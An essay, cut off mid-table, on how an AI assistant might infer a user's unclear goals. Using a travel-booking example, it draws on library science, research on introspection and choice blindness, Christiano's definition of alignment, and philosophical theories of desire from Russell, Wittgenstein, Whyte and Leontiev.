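# Can an assistant understand what moves a user whose goals are unclear?

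## What does it mean for a user's goals to be unclear?

An AI assistant is a computer program, now usually built around a large language model, that people direct in ordinary language. Older software made people pick from a menu or fill in a form, which settled most questions about what they wanted. With an assistant, people can type whatever they like, and their words often leave open what they are trying to achieve and why. Working out people's goals is an old problem. Philosophers ask what makes a desire a desire for one thing rather than another, and psychologists study what moves people to act. Reference librarians have long had to find out what readers were really looking for. More recently, computer scientists have built mathematical models in which a machine infers a person's goal from their behaviour.

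Unclear goals matter more once assistants act as well as answer. In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) give the example of systems that book flights and buy groceries, where a misunderstanding can cost money before anyone notices it. They argue that the user and assistant need "common ground" about the user's goals, a term from research on human conversation for what both sides know and can assume the other knows. The user must be able to state a goal and also check that the assistant has understood it. This assumes that the user has a goal to state.

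A user who asks for "a place to stay for a few days in March" may want to rest, finish a piece of writing, or see a friend in another town. The same request calls for a different answer in each case. If she wants to rest, quiet matters a great deal and the exact location hardly at all. If she wants to write, she will need a desk and decent light. If she wants to see her friend, a dull room two streets from the friend's flat is better than a lovely one an hour away, and the dates depend on when the friend is free.

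In this example, the user is the *principal*, the person on whose behalf the assistant acts. A *goal* is a state of affairs that a person is trying to bring about, such as having a room for some nights in March. A *motive* is what moves the person to pursue the goal. One goal can be the motive for a smaller one, as when the user wants a room so that she can finish the piece of writing. A *need* is a general lack or requirement that several things could meet. If the user is exhausted, she needs rest, which she might get from a cottage by the sea or from a week at home with the phone off.

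The wording of a request may reveal very little about the user's motive. *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions* (Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran, 2025) classifies what users asked for in 1,193 conversations with AI systems. It sorts the requests by what the user visibly did and leaves out motives, because very different motives can lie behind the same action.

### Four ways a goal can be unclear

"Unclear" covers at least four situations, and help that works in one can be useless in another.

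The user may know exactly what she wants but not have said so. She is going to see her friend, and either it didn't occur to her that this matters to the booking or she considered it private. Her request is *underspecified*, meaning that it leaves out something the assistant needs in order to do what she wants. The assistant can fix this by asking one question ("What brings you there?"), and it might also find the answer in a calendar she has shared.

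Sometimes the user has said what she wants, but in words that fit several goals. Suppose she adds that she is after "some peace". She means peace to write, and the assistant takes it as peace to sleep. This request is underspecified too, but the problem is harder to notice because she thinks she has explained herself and the assistant sees nothing missing to ask about. It helps to ask whether she wants a quiet place to sleep or a quiet place to work. She already knows which she wants and can say so once she sees both readings.

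The user may also have an *unformed goal*, one she has not yet settled. The draft is late, she is sleeping badly, and the friend keeps inviting her, but she has not decided which of these the trip is for. Asking her the purpose of the trip does little good, because she has no complete answer to give, and it may do some harm. People tend to answer the questions they are asked, so she may name the first respectable purpose that comes to mind, such as finishing the draft, and the assistant would then look for places with desks. Showing her a few contrasting places would probably help more, since people form some preferences only while choosing.

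In the last and most awkward situation, the user sincerely says she is going away to write, but she is mistaken about her own motive. Every place she lingers over is in the friend's town, and she turns down cabins with better desks. Perhaps the friend is what moves her, or perhaps she just likes the cafés there. Her answer is clear and confident but may be wrong, and repeating the question will only produce the same answer. The assistant can tentatively mention the pattern and keep a few places on the list that would suit either purpose.

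Any of these users could open with the same short message, so the assistant has to find out both what the user's goal is and in what way it is unclear. These two tasks require different questions.

### Asking for something one cannot describe

Librarians had a theory of this well before there were language models. Taylor, in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968), interviewed librarians in specialist libraries for sixty to ninety minutes each, and had about twenty undergraduates keep records of their own searches. He described four levels that a person's question goes through on its way to the reference desk. Applied to the user and her trip, they look like this:

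1. The *visceral* need is actual but unexpressed, and may amount to a vague dissatisfaction. The user is out of sorts and has not asked herself why.
2. The *conscious* need is a description in the person's own mind, ambiguous and rambling. Over coffee she would bring up the draft, the bad nights and the invitation in one breath.
3. The *formalized* need is a reasoned statement in concrete terms. She wants three or four quiet nights, within two hours by train, to finish the draft.
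4. The *compromised* need is the question recast to suit what the system can deliver. She asks for a place to stay for a few days in March.

Taylor called all four of these "needs", though in the vocabulary above only the visceral one clearly is, and the compromised one is a request. The label "compromised" fits the example well, because her sentence gives only the kind of details found on a booking form, such as a type of thing, a length of stay and a date. It leaves out her purpose, quite possibly because booking forms have no box for it.

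On this account, a good librarian works backwards from the compromised question to the formalized one, and sometimes to the conscious one, before planning a search. This is necessary because, Taylor found, people tend to open with a definite request, even the name of a particular publication, unless they know the librarian well. One inquirer asked for an address from a directory but needed a search on moulds. Another asked to verify that a certain place existed but wanted information on rat repellents. A precise request therefore doesn't prove that the user's goal is clear, and an assistant that asks questions only when a request looks vague will not question people like these.

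Taylor judged motive to be probably the most critical of the five kinds of information that librarians try to get from an inquirer, because people who cannot define what they want can often still say why they need it. This is encouraging for anyone building an assistant. A user may be unable to describe the right room but able to say that the draft is due in April. However, one librarian told Taylor that researchers sent to the library on a vice president's behalf frequently did not know what the inquiry was for. When they didn't know, questioning them could not reveal the motive, because the need was the vice president's.

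The evidence for Taylor's four levels is weaker than their fame suggests. Pikas (2007), in *Communication is the Key Skill for Reference Librarians*, pointed out that the levels did not come from his interviews. Taylor had presented them in an earlier paper and credited them in part to another author. His 1968 article also leaves out how he chose the interviewees and how he analysed what they told him. The levels are best used as terms for describing what happens at the reference desk. The claim about motives has somewhat better support, since most of the librarians he interviewed volunteered it from experience, but it is their impression and he did not measure it.

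A person may be unable to say what she wants simply because she knows too little about her problem. Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982), in *ASK for Information Retrieval*, proposed that people look for information when they recognise an *anomalous state of knowledge*, meaning a gap or incoherence in what they know about some problem. To specify what would fill the gap, they would need some of the very knowledge they lack. Search systems of the time ignored this difficulty. They worked on a "best-match" principle, returning the text that most resembled the query, which assumed that users could describe the document they needed. But there is little reason to expect a query to resemble that document, since the query comes from what the user does not know and the document sets out what its author knows.

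Belkin and his colleagues concluded that a system should ask users about their problem rather than have them specify the information they need. For the second half of *ASK for Information Retrieval*, they interviewed 27 people, most of them about to use a literature-search service at the University of London, and asked each to talk for a few minutes about their research and the problem that had led to the search. They added eight written queries from the service's files and turned each of the 35 statements into a map of associated words. In the researchers' judgement, best-match retrieval suited only two of the 35. About 63 per cent of the interviewees returned a questionnaire on their maps, and they generally found the maps adequate, though they complained that some of the links were too weak. This design study shows that people will readily describe a problem when invited, but not whether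 a search based on such descriptions finds better documents.

Belkin's account covers only some unclear goals. It describes a user who has decided to finish her draft but cannot specify what sort of place would help. A user who has not decided what the trip is for lacks something besides knowledge. More facts about cottages might help her decide, but she would still have to make the decision.

### When people are wrong about their own reasons

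The librarians' method depends on asking people why. Two well-known experiments give grounds for caution about the answers.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The task was presented as a consumer survey, but all four pairs were identical. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked about it directly, usually with a worried glance. A companion survey of 378 people, using four different nightgowns, showed the same preference for items on the right. The researchers found the effect by accident, while trying and failing to influence people's choices with scent.

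They proposed that people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly lead someone to make it, rather than by observing what led them to it. On this account, people are right only when the real influence is noticeable and sounds like a reason. In another of their experiments, students memorised pairs of words, including "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, learning the pairs doubled the frequency of the target answers (here, Tide) from 10 to 20 per cent. The students almost never mentioned the word pairs when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. When the experimenter asked specifically about the words, about a third said they had probably had an effect.

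If that is how people explain themselves, the user's "I'm going away to write" is partly a guess at what such trips are usually for. It is unclear how far to rely on this. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They also granted that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that a person's stated reason could have mattered more than the hidden influence, even where that influence was real. Critics have argued that some of the related studies used unsuitable statistical tests, and that reanalysed data from one of them suggest people do have some access to their own mental processes.

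*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a philosophical objection to what the stocking survey tested. It argues that the sceptics have confused a decision with its causes. The position of the stockings is a cause of the decision, but introspection, if it reveals anything, reveals the deciding itself. Someone who doesn't know the causes may still be well placed to report on that. The paper also argues that the sceptics fail to distinguish introspection from reasoning and recollection, which are different ways of arriving at an answer.

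The objection seems right, but it helps an assistant only a little. A user who is asked "why this one?" still has to reason her way to an answer, and answers of that kind proved unreliable in the stocking survey. However, a shopper who didn't know that the right-hand position influenced her choice could still know that she was trying to pick the best pair. Taylor's inquirers were reporting a similar kind of aim when they explained what they meant to do with the information. The stocking survey didn't test reports of aims, so it doesn't show that people don't know what they are trying to do.

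The survey is also limited because it shows a pattern across a group and cannot identify which individuals gave a false reason. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) overcame this limit with a card trick. The experimenters showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. In three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) later presented this method, called *choice blindness*, as the research programme that Nisbett and Wilson's article had never produced.

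Participants immediately noticed 46 of the 354 swaps, or 13 per cent. Counting every later sign of detection, including in interviews after the experiment, raises the figure to 26 per cent at most. Participants noticed somewhat more swaps when they had unlimited time to look, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. Most people explained a choice they had not made, and independent raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and certain as explanations of real choices. Some cited features that only the swapped-in face had, so these cannot have been their reasons for choosing. A few praised a smile while holding the photograph of a solemn woman, so they were evidently still giving their original reason.

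People may have noticed the trick and been too polite or embarrassed to say so. Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled this out, though his own team conducted them. Another concern is that nothing depended on which face people chose, which makes that choice different from a trip to see a friend. The effect does extend beyond faces. When members of the same group secretly switched samples that people had tasted or smelled, people detected no more than a third of the switches. The reverse also happens. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) found that people confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted because they had reached it by a wrong action, and their later preferences shifted as a result.

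If the user picks a cabin and explains the choice fluently, her explanation gives the assistant only weak evidence of what drew her to it. Her confidence adds little, since people in these experiments sounded just as sure when they explained choices they had never made. What she says about her plans is better evidence, though the experiments didn't test this.

### "Trying to do what the user wants"

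In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a definition of a well-intentioned assistant that many people in the field have since used. He suggested that an AI is *aligned* with its operator (the principal in the March example) when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. The definition sets aside how much the assistant knows and how skilled it is. In Christiano's example, an assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges has made a mistake but is still aligned, because it was trying to get what the person wanted. Philosophers call this a *de dicto* reading, in which the assistant aims at "whatever the person wants" and may be wrong about what that is. An aligned assistant would also try to judge when to ask, weighing how much the matter means to the person, how sure it already is, and how annoying the question would be.

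The definition works well when the user has a settled goal that she left unsaid or stated ambiguously, because there is a fact about what she wants. If she wants a cottage to write in and the assistant books one suited to sleeping, it has made the same mistake as in the apples example.

The definition starts to fail when the user's goal is unformed, because "whatever she wants" then refers to nothing definite, like "the winner" of a race nobody has run yet. The assistant can try in good faith, but no particular booking would count as right. She probably does want something more general, such as a better March or help making up her mind, but many bookings are compatible with a better March, and the definition gives no way to choose among them. It also has a loophole, since an assistant that talked her into wanting whatever was easiest to book would then be doing what she wants.

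A user who is mistaken about her motive presents the opposite difficulty, too many candidate goals instead of too few. She says she wants to write, but the pattern in her choices suggests that she wants to be near her friend. If the assistant acts on her stated goal, it may book her a good place to write in a town away from her friend. Acting on the other goal would override her own word, on evidence she could reasonably dispute. Christiano remarked that "what H wants" (H being the operator) is an even more problematic phrase than "trying", and that clarifying it is part of the work still to do. Suppose the assistant books the room near the friend, and she comes home delighted but with nothing written. The assistant has pleased her, but whether it did what she wanted depends on whether she wanted to write or to see her friend.

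## What makes a want a want for one thing rather than another?

The user who came home delighted with nothing written raises an old philosophical question about what determines which thing a person wanted. The *object* of a want is the thing or state of affairs it is for. Bertrand Russell held that the object is whatever ends the wanting. The user's restlessness stopped when she saw her friend, so on his view her friend was what she wanted. For Ludwig Wittgenstein, the object was what she wished for, a finished draft, even though she didn't get it. Later philosophers have tried to repair one of these answers or combine them.

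### Wanting as restlessness

Russell (1921), in *The Analysis of Mind*, argued against the common-sense view that a desire is an attitude towards something imagined. On that view, "I hope it will rain" and "I expect it will rain" seem to involve the same image of rain with a different feeling attached. The imagined thing comes first, and the discomfort of not having it and the efforts to get it follow. Russell admitted that he could not refute this view by logic, but he thought that facts about animals and about people's mistaken accounts of themselves made it less and less plausible.

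A hungry animal is restless. It goes to places where food often turns up, sniffs about, hurries to the food once it is near, eats, and then very likely lies down to sleep. Anyone watching can tell that it is hungry without knowing what, if anything, goes through its mind. A bird building its first nest can hardly foresee the young it will feed there, so some impulse must prompt each step in turn. Russell concluded that an animal's desire is a feature of its actions, and that human desires are the same at bottom. His account runs as follows:

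1. A sensation or other mental occurrence involves *discomfort*, which means that it sets off movements tending to bring about a change in which the occurrence itself stops.
2. The movements continue until they produce a certain result, unless death, an accident or some new impulse interrupts them. The whole series is a *behaviour-cycle*.
3. The result normally brings a period of quiescence and pleasure. *Pleasure* here means a state that prompts no movement, or only movements that prolong it.
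4. This result is the *purpose* of the cycle, and the animal *desires* it for as long as the cycle lasts.

On this account, desire is a push rather than a pull. The result can be more or less definite. Hunger requires only food in general, but seeing a particular piece of food can create a desire for that piece. In the March example, the user feels out of sorts, starts looking at places to stay, keeps looking, and becomes calm only when she is sitting in her friend's kitchen. She could have wanted to see her friend without ever thinking "I want to see my friend."

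People, unlike most animals, have opinions about what they want. Russell called a desire *conscious* when the person has a true belief about what would bring quiescence. The belief can easily be false, because only experience shows what makes a given discomfort stop. People are rarely wrong about hunger, but they are more often wrong about desires they have seldom or never acted on and impulses they have learned to suppress. People who punish, for instance, may believe they want to reform the wicked, but Russell argued that the criminal law would have been less severe if reform had been the motive. He thought most of them had never examined their vindictiveness, rather than hidden it from themselves.

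Russell concludes that we learn our own motives as we learn other people's, by observing what we do and inferring which desire would prompt it. If so, when the user says she is going away to write, she is giving one observer's opinion, although she has seen more of her own behaviour than anyone else has. Russell's claim is stronger than the stocking survey supports, since the survey didn't test what people say about their aims.

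A mistaken belief about a desire can also create a new one. Russell thought that believing we want something tends to make us want it, partly because it is uncomfortable to believe that we lack a thing we want. He imagined a jilted lover who wants revenge but is too vain, and too convinced that he is civilised, to recognise it. The man feels restless and eventually decides that he wants to go round the world. He wants this enough to go, but he finds travel disappointing until he hears that someone has jilted the woman in turn. His wish to travel is a *secondary desire*, and satisfying it does not relieve the original restlessness. Similarly, if the user is wrong in thinking that she wants to write, saying that she does may give her a real desire to write on top of whatever first moved her, and finishing a draft would then leave her as restless as before.

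### The punch and the apple

Wittgenstein objected that if he wanted to eat an apple and someone took away his appetite by punching him in the stomach, then on Russell's account the punch was what he had wanted all along. Baumann points out in *Ludwig's Punch and Bertie's Comeback* that Wittgenstein had criticised this kind of view in his early notebooks, before Russell defended it.

Baumann finds two objections in the example, and Russell can fairly answer the first by saying that wanting can stop in different ways. Someone who resigns himself to not having spaghetti carbonara tonight stops wanting it, but he has neither got it nor found anything to please him. Being punched is likewise not a pleasure in Russell's sense, because a person in that state will usually try to get out of it. Russell could also require that the relief come from behaviour that the discomfort caused, which would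 rule out both the punch and a happiness drug slipped into the person's coffee. He would have more trouble dismissing the punch as an accident that interrupted the cycle. As Baumann observes, what counts as an accident depends on where the cycle was heading, which the theory was supposed to explain.

The second objection is more fundamental, and Baumann thinks the theory can't be repaired to meet it. Russell treated the link between a want and its object as causal, to be discovered by waiting to see what happens. Wittgenstein held that saying what one wishes for already says what would fulfil the wish. "I should like an apple" does not mean that the speaker predicts that an apple will quell some feeling of discontent. Everyone understands a person who says "I wished for an apple but a pear has satisfied me". In Russell's sense of wishing the remark is nonsense, because the pear satisfied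 the person and so must have been what they wished for.

Many wishes also never come true. If a rail strike keeps the user at home in March, she still wanted something, but her seeking never reached an end that could show what it was. Russell's defenders could say that the object is whatever *would* have ended her seeking. Baumann replies that this changes the theory a good deal, since desires would then consist partly of dispositions that may never show in behaviour. Baumann adds that it is unclear how the change would help with desires for impossible things.

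Some of Baumann's other examples show that different wants can go with the same behaviour or the same relief. Wanting one candidate to win an election differs from wanting the other to lose, even if the same result brings the same pleasure. A man who reaches for a cup of hemlock may want to die or may only be thirsty. Wants also enter into reasoning. Annie wants a ham sandwich and believes that the shop next door sells them, so she wants to go to the shop. What she wants and believes connects these steps, and it is hard to see how discomfort and its eventual relief could connect them.

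Wittgenstein's view does not guarantee that people know what they want, since someone can want something definite and still describe it wrongly. An assistant designed on his principles could therefore still doubt a user's account of what she wants. The view also doesn't explain how a state of someone's brain comes to be about apples, which is the main reason some philosophers have gone back to Russell's approach.

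### Getting a thing and being content with it

The word "satisfied" often blurs two ideas, which Annie's sandwich helps separate. If she gets the ham sandwich she wanted, there is *fulfilment*, because what she wanted has come about. She may still be hungry afterwards and wish she had never ordered it. In that case there is no *satisfaction*, which requires that she stop wanting and be content. If she instead gets a cheese sandwich and it pleases her more than the ham would have, she is satisfied, but her want for a ham sandwich was never fulfilled.

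Getting what one wants differs from being satisfied, and the two fail for different reasons. If the user finishes her draft in a quiet cottage and comes home feeling flat, the assistant did what she wanted, but she was wrong about how it would feel. If she comes home delighted from her friend's town without having written anything, she is satisfied, but her stated wish is unfulfilled. An assistant that took her delight as proof that it had understood her goal would make the same mistake as someone who concludes that Annie must have wanted cheese.

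Baumann nevertheless thinks that fulfilment and satisfaction are connected, and that Russell was right about this. It is very odd to say "I want to eat an apple but that won't satisfy me!" This can make sense if the speaker means that one apple won't be enough, or that an apple is the least bad fruit on offer. But he argues that a rational person cannot believe both that she wants something and that getting it would not satisfy her in any way. The connection is between these two beliefs, so getting what one wants can still be disappointing. Over time, people learn which things content them and come to want those things partly for that reason.

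This seems a sensible division of labour, but it doesn't cover every want. Someone who wants to be cremated doesn't expect to be content afterwards. Baumann at one point widens the condition so that the thing wanted need only be satisfying or "choice-worthy" in some way, which accommodates cremation. The wider condition is close to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's idea that a person who wants something must be able to say what is desirable about it. It also has much less to do with Russell, because a thing can be worth choosing even if getting it relieves nobody's discomfort.

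### Adding reinforcement

In 1991 the philosopher Jamie Whyte proposed a repair to the theory that a want is for whatever ends it. He hoped to explain what wants are for in terms of causes and effects alone, without assuming at the outset that any mental state is about anything. The object of a want, he suggested, is what makes the want go away *in a way that reinforces the behaviour that led to it*. Chandler (2006), in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*, gives the idea a more formal statement. For a desire *D*, an action *A* and a state of affairs *G*, *G* is what *D* is for if and only if:

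1. *D* causes *A*, *A* causes *G*, and *G* makes *D* go away; and
2. *D*'s going away makes it more likely that *D* will cause *A* in future.

Someone who craves chocolate goes to the fridge and eats some, and the craving stops. The next time she has the craving, she is more likely to go to the fridge. The punch meets the first condition at best, since losing your appetite to a punch doesn't make you more inclined to seek another when you're hungry. Chandler makes the same point with sour milk, which may well end a desire for food but doesn't encourage anyone to drink it again.

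Russell had come close to this himself. An animal that falls off a cliff struggles until it reaches the ground and then lies still, which looks rather like a behaviour-cycle. He asked why we aren't tempted to say that the animal desired to hit the ground. He answered partly that the fall is obviously mechanical, and partly that an animal that survives tends not to do it again. He didn't include this second point in his definition of desire.

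Whyte saw that his condition could still give the wrong answer, because a want can be fulfilled without going away. Suppose a woman wants some cherries, and someone slips a bag of them into her handbag without her noticing. Her want is fulfilled, since she now has cherries. But she doesn't know this and may never find out, so she goes on wanting them and nothing she did is reinforced.

The condition can also pick out something the woman did not want. Imagine she wants to eat genuine cherries, because she believes they are healthier, but cannot tell them from good imitations. She buys imitation cherries from a stall, enjoys them, stops wanting cherries, and returns to the same stall next time. The imitations ended her want and reinforced what she did to get them. By Whyte's test, they were what she wanted, although she wanted to avoid them.

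To deal with both cases, Whyte added that the object of a want is what would have these effects under *normal conditions*. He explained "normal" in terms of better senses. The object of a person's want is whatever would keep making the want disappear and reinforcing her behaviour, however good her senses became. With better senses, the woman would notice the cherries in her handbag and recognise the imitations. Whyte couldn't define normal conditions as those in which a want goes away only when the person gets what it is for, because that would assume what he was trying to explain. He couldn't define them as the usual conditions either, since people might usually be mistaken, as they would be in a town where most of the cherries on sale were imitations.

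Anandi Hattiangadi has argued that this is also circular, because we cannot decide what would count as an improvement in someone's senses without assumptions about what she wants. Whyte could reply that an improvement is an ability to tell more things apart, which makes no mention of wants. But this definition is too broad. If the woman could tell one subatomic particle from another, her senses would be far better, yet how she would then react to a bowl of cherries seems to have nothing to do with what she wants today. The relevant differences are between having cherries and not having them, and between real cherries and imitations, and they are relevant because of what she wants. Finer senses might even change her wants. For instance, she might like any ripe cherry now but insist on a particular acidity once she could taste it. Hattiangadi's charge therefore seems correct, although it takes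 a longer argument than hers to show it.

Even if the theory works for cherries, it has trouble with a person's desire to be cremated or for her distant descendants to prosper, because she won't be there for the fulfilment to reinforce anything. Whyte hoped to explain such desires indirectly. The objects of some basic desires would settle what certain beliefs are about, because a belief is true in just those circumstances in which the actions it prompts would succeed. Those beliefs would then settle the objects of other desires, because each desire would be for whatever it was guaranteed to bring about if the beliefs behind the action were true.

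Chandler argues that this plan cannot get beyond its first stage. The belief that a shop is open might combine with a desire for chocolate, but it might also combine with a desire to post a parcel. To work out when the belief is true, we would need to know the objects of *all* the desires it can combine with, and so far the theory gives us only the object of the desire for chocolate. If the belief combined only with that desire, it couldn't help us find the object of any other. Chandler also doubts the last stage, since actions based on true beliefs guarantee many things that nobody cares about. If everything the user believes about trains and addresses is true, her trip will bring some income to a landlord, but his income is not what she wants.

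A more modest version of the reinforcement account starts with desires for experiences rather than for things like cherries and chocolate. Shojaeenejad (2017), in *Success Semantics*, argues that the account is true of desires for one's own experiences, such as a chocolate-like taste. These *sensory inclinations* also include itches, thirst and the urge to be rid of a pain. A person can have chocolate without noticing, or think she has it when she doesn't, but these mistakes make no difference to whether she gets the taste. Imitations are no longer a problem, because a fake that tastes exactly right satisfies a craving for the taste. Someone who believes she craves genuine cherries might even discover that imitations quell the craving equally well, and conclude that she was wrong. At least for cravings, then, Russell was right that we can learn what we want by observing what satisfies the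 desire.

Shojaeenejad proposes to build up to more complicated desires in stages. A desire is for an outcome if it combines with the person's beliefs to cause behaviour that would make the outcome more probable if those beliefs were true. This condition is easier to meet than Whyte's guarantee, but the trip also makes the landlord's income more probable, so Chandler's second worry seems to remain.

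The modest version directly covers only part of one of the user's three possible purposes, the craving for sleep. Wanting to see a friend is like wanting genuine cherries. A flawless impostor might leave the user perfectly content, but she would not have seen her friend. She also wants the draft to be finished, and merely believing she had finished it would not satisfy that want. Something other than the relief she feels must make these wants about a particular friend or a particular piece of writing.

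### Wants are more specific than requests

If the content of a wish decides what someone wants, we need a way to identify that content. Delia Graff Fara, a philosopher of language, argued that a person's words usually specify it incompletely. In one of her examples, the sentence "Fiona wants to catch a fish" is true, but it leaves out that Fiona wants a fish she can eat and that is big enough for a meal. Catching a poisoned minnow would not give her what she wants. Similarly, in Baumann's example, Mary may want the quarrel between her friends to end without wanting to end it by shooting them.

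Some philosophers reply that Fiona does get what she wanted when she lands the minnow, and is merely unhappy about it. Since people's intuitions about this differ, Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting what you want*, try to settle the matter by looking at what people are disposed to do. Millie is eating a chocolate chip cookie and says that she wants to drink some milk, but that the milk in the refrigerator is spoiled. Nothing stands between her and the refrigerator, yet she doesn't drink it. The argument then goes:

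1. If Millie had a desire that drinking any milk at all would fulfil, she would be disposed to do what she believed would result in her drinking milk.
2. She is not disposed to do this, since she believes that the spoiled milk is the only milk available and leaves it where it is.
3. So she has no desire that drinking any milk at all would fulfil, even though she does want to drink milk.

When Millie says she wants to drink milk, what she says is strictly true, not just a convenient approximation. Grant and Phillips-Brown compare her with Brigitte, who lives just outside Paris but tells people at a party in London that she lives there. If pressed, Brigitte has to take it back. Millie has nothing to take back if someone asks whether she wants milk or *fresh* milk, because she wants both. She is more like Yannick, who lives in the Marais and truthfully says that he lives in Paris.

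This answers the objection well, but there is another way to resist the argument. Perhaps Millie does have a plain desire for milk, but her dislike of spoiled milk outweighs it. She would leave the refrigerator shut in either case. Which description is right makes little difference to an assistant about to pour her a drink.

*Underspecifying Desires* (2023) makes the general point that when it is true that someone wants something, that thing may be necessary for fulfilling her desire without being sufficient. The user's desire requires a place to stay in March, but not just any place would fulfill it. A bunk in a twelve-bed dormitory is a place to stay, but it would probably be no good for resting or writing. People who know exactly what they want still leave out most of what would spoil it, and they could hardly list it all if they tried. The user didn't rule out the dormitory for this reason,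 rather than because her goal is unformed or because she was keeping something private.

The argument about Millie also suggests that an assistant might learn from the user's behaviour what her words leave out. If she turns down several places that match every word of her request, those refusals are evidence of what she wants. Her behaviour can be evidence of what her wish is for without being what the wish consists in, as Russell thought it was.

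### When a want has lapsed

People can also mean different things by "satisfied", and so disagree about whether someone got what she wanted. Shaw (2019), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, distinguishes three concepts. The first is that the thing desired has come about. The second is that the person's desire, as a state of mind, has a content that has come true. These two usually go together, and both are kinds of fulfilment. The third is that the desire has *terminated normally*, as a desire to eat does when the person eats and feels full.

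Normal termination is closer to satisfaction, but it is not the same as the contentment that Annie got from her cheese sandwich. Shaw thinks it plausible that a desire can end normally only if the person gets what it was for. A pill that erased the desire to eat would end it, but not normally. Someone with an insatiable desire to eat could get what he desires, by eating, without the desire ever ending. For appetites, Shaw bases the standard of normality on the biological mechanisms that produce hunger and switch it off. Like Whyte, Shaw does not take "normal" to mean usual. This standard is reasonable for hunger, and Shaw defends it only for appetites. We have no comparable mechanism for determining how a desire to finish a piece of writing should end.

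The distinction helps with a puzzle about desires that people lose. Tom wants to eat, loses the desire, and then eats anyway so as not to offend his host. It sounds wrong to say that he satisfied his earlier desire, although what he desired happened. Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley concluded from such cases that a desire can be "cancelled", and so neither satisfied nor frustrated, and they proposed a more complicated theory of desire to allow for this. Shaw thinks their theory is unnecessary. What Tom desired did happen, but his desire didn't terminate normally when he ate, because he had already lost it.

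An assistant that keeps a list of a user's requests will run into some that the user no longer wants met. Suppose she asks in January for a place to stay in March, and by February no longer wants to go. Booking the room would bring about what she once wanted, and she would be right to complain. But some wants still give others a reason to act after the person has stopped having them. Shaw discusses a contrast drawn by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A passing wish to go swimming by moonlight gives no one a reason to arrange the swim once the wish has passed. If Alice wanted a particular song at her funeral, however, her executor has some reason to have it played, even though she no longer wants anything. Shaw leaves open why the two differ. An assistant would need at least a rough idea of which wants stop giving it a reason to act once they have passed, as the wish for the March trip probably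 does.

### What an assistant should look for

On Russell's view, the assistant should look for what ends the user's search, noting what started it, which places she passed over, and what made her stop. She might stop only because she is tired or has run out of money, as in the punch example. Whyte's repair would have the assistant check whether she acts the same way the next time she feels like this. But such evidence comes late. A single trip in March offers no second trial, and the assistant has to book it before seeing whether it leaves her calm. Records of earlier trips might help, if she took them for similar reasons.

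On Wittgenstein's view, the assistant should look for the content of the user's wish, and it can start before booking anything. It might ask, "If you came home rested but hadn't written a word, would you have got what you went for?" The question is about what would fulfil her wish, so she can answer it without knowing what caused the wish or predicting how she will feel. If she says no, writing is at least part of what she wants. Her answer could still be mistaken, and if she keeps turning down cabins with good desks, the assistant has some reason to doubt it.

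The two views differ most over the user whose goal is unformed. On Wittgenstein's view, she has not yet wished for anything definite enough to book, so questions cannot uncover such a wish. On Russell's view, her restlessness may already be a want for whatever would end it, even if neither she nor the assistant can yet say what that is. His view is attractive to anyone designing an assistant, because there would always be an answer to find. But it also implies that the assistant would succeed if it calmed her down by wearing her out with questions until she gave up on the trip.

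It is safer to say that the content of her wish determines what she wants, and to treat her satisfaction as evidence about what she might do well to want in future. Her delight at seeing her friend is a reason for her to consider visiting again, and for the assistant to suggest a visit the next time she asks for a few days away, but it doesn't show that she never wanted to write.

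## How does a general need become a want for a particular thing?

If the content of a wish determines what someone wants, we still need to explain how the wish got that content. The user in the March example may at first just be exhausted. Three weeks later she wants one particular cottage by the sea, and is annoyed that someone else has booked it. The Soviet psychologist Aleksei Leontiev tried to explain this kind of change in his *activity theory*, which studies people through the purposeful things they do rather than their responses to stimuli.

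### When a need meets its object

Psychologists use the word "need" both for the condition of lacking something and for whatever steers a person towards a particular thing. In *The Problem of Activity and Psychology*, a chapter of a book that appeared in English in 1978, Leontiev keeps these apart. He quotes the physiologist Ivan Sechenov, who observed that hunger can get an animal on its feet and make its hunt more or less fervent, but that nothing in hunger sends the hunt one way rather than another. On Leontiev's account, a need acquires a direction as follows:

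1. The need begins as an internal condition. By itself it produces only general excitement and undirected searching.
2. The person or animal meets an object that can answer the need. Leontiev calls this an "extraordinary act", because it fills the need with content from the surrounding world.
3. The need now directs activity towards that object, and the object becomes the motive.

The object a person comes to want can be in front of them or only imagined. Andy Blunden, an Australian writer on activity theory, gives an example in *Vygotsky and Activity Theory*. A person needs food but acts only when they come across, for example, a delicacy in a shop window or the ingredients in their own kitchen. They then shop in the first case and cook in the second.

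The undirected searching resembles the start of Russell's cycle of behaviour. Russell already counted this restlessness as a desire, but Leontiev argues in *Activity and Personality*, a later chapter of the same book, that a need has no sharply outlined object until something first satisfies it. The user's exhaustion rules out many things, but it doesn't favour the cottage over a week at home. If Leontiev is right, asking which place she really wants can't uncover anything at this stage, as on Wittgenstein's view. Leontiev is less clear about wants for things a person has never had. Someone can long for a writing retreat without having been on one, and presumably imagining the retreat then takes the place of the first satisfaction.

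Leontiev cites Darwin, Pavlov and students of animal behaviour in support of the "meeting", but describes no experiment of his own on it. He also holds that every activity has a motive, and that an activity which seems to have none has a hidden one. It is hard to think of an observation that would count against this claim. His account is more useful as a way of describing how wants form than as an established finding.

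### Activity, action and operation

Leontiev divides what people do into three levels. If the user is going away to write, they look like this:

| Level | What defines it | In the March example |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | A motive, meaning the object that answers a need | Writing, for the sake of the finished piece |
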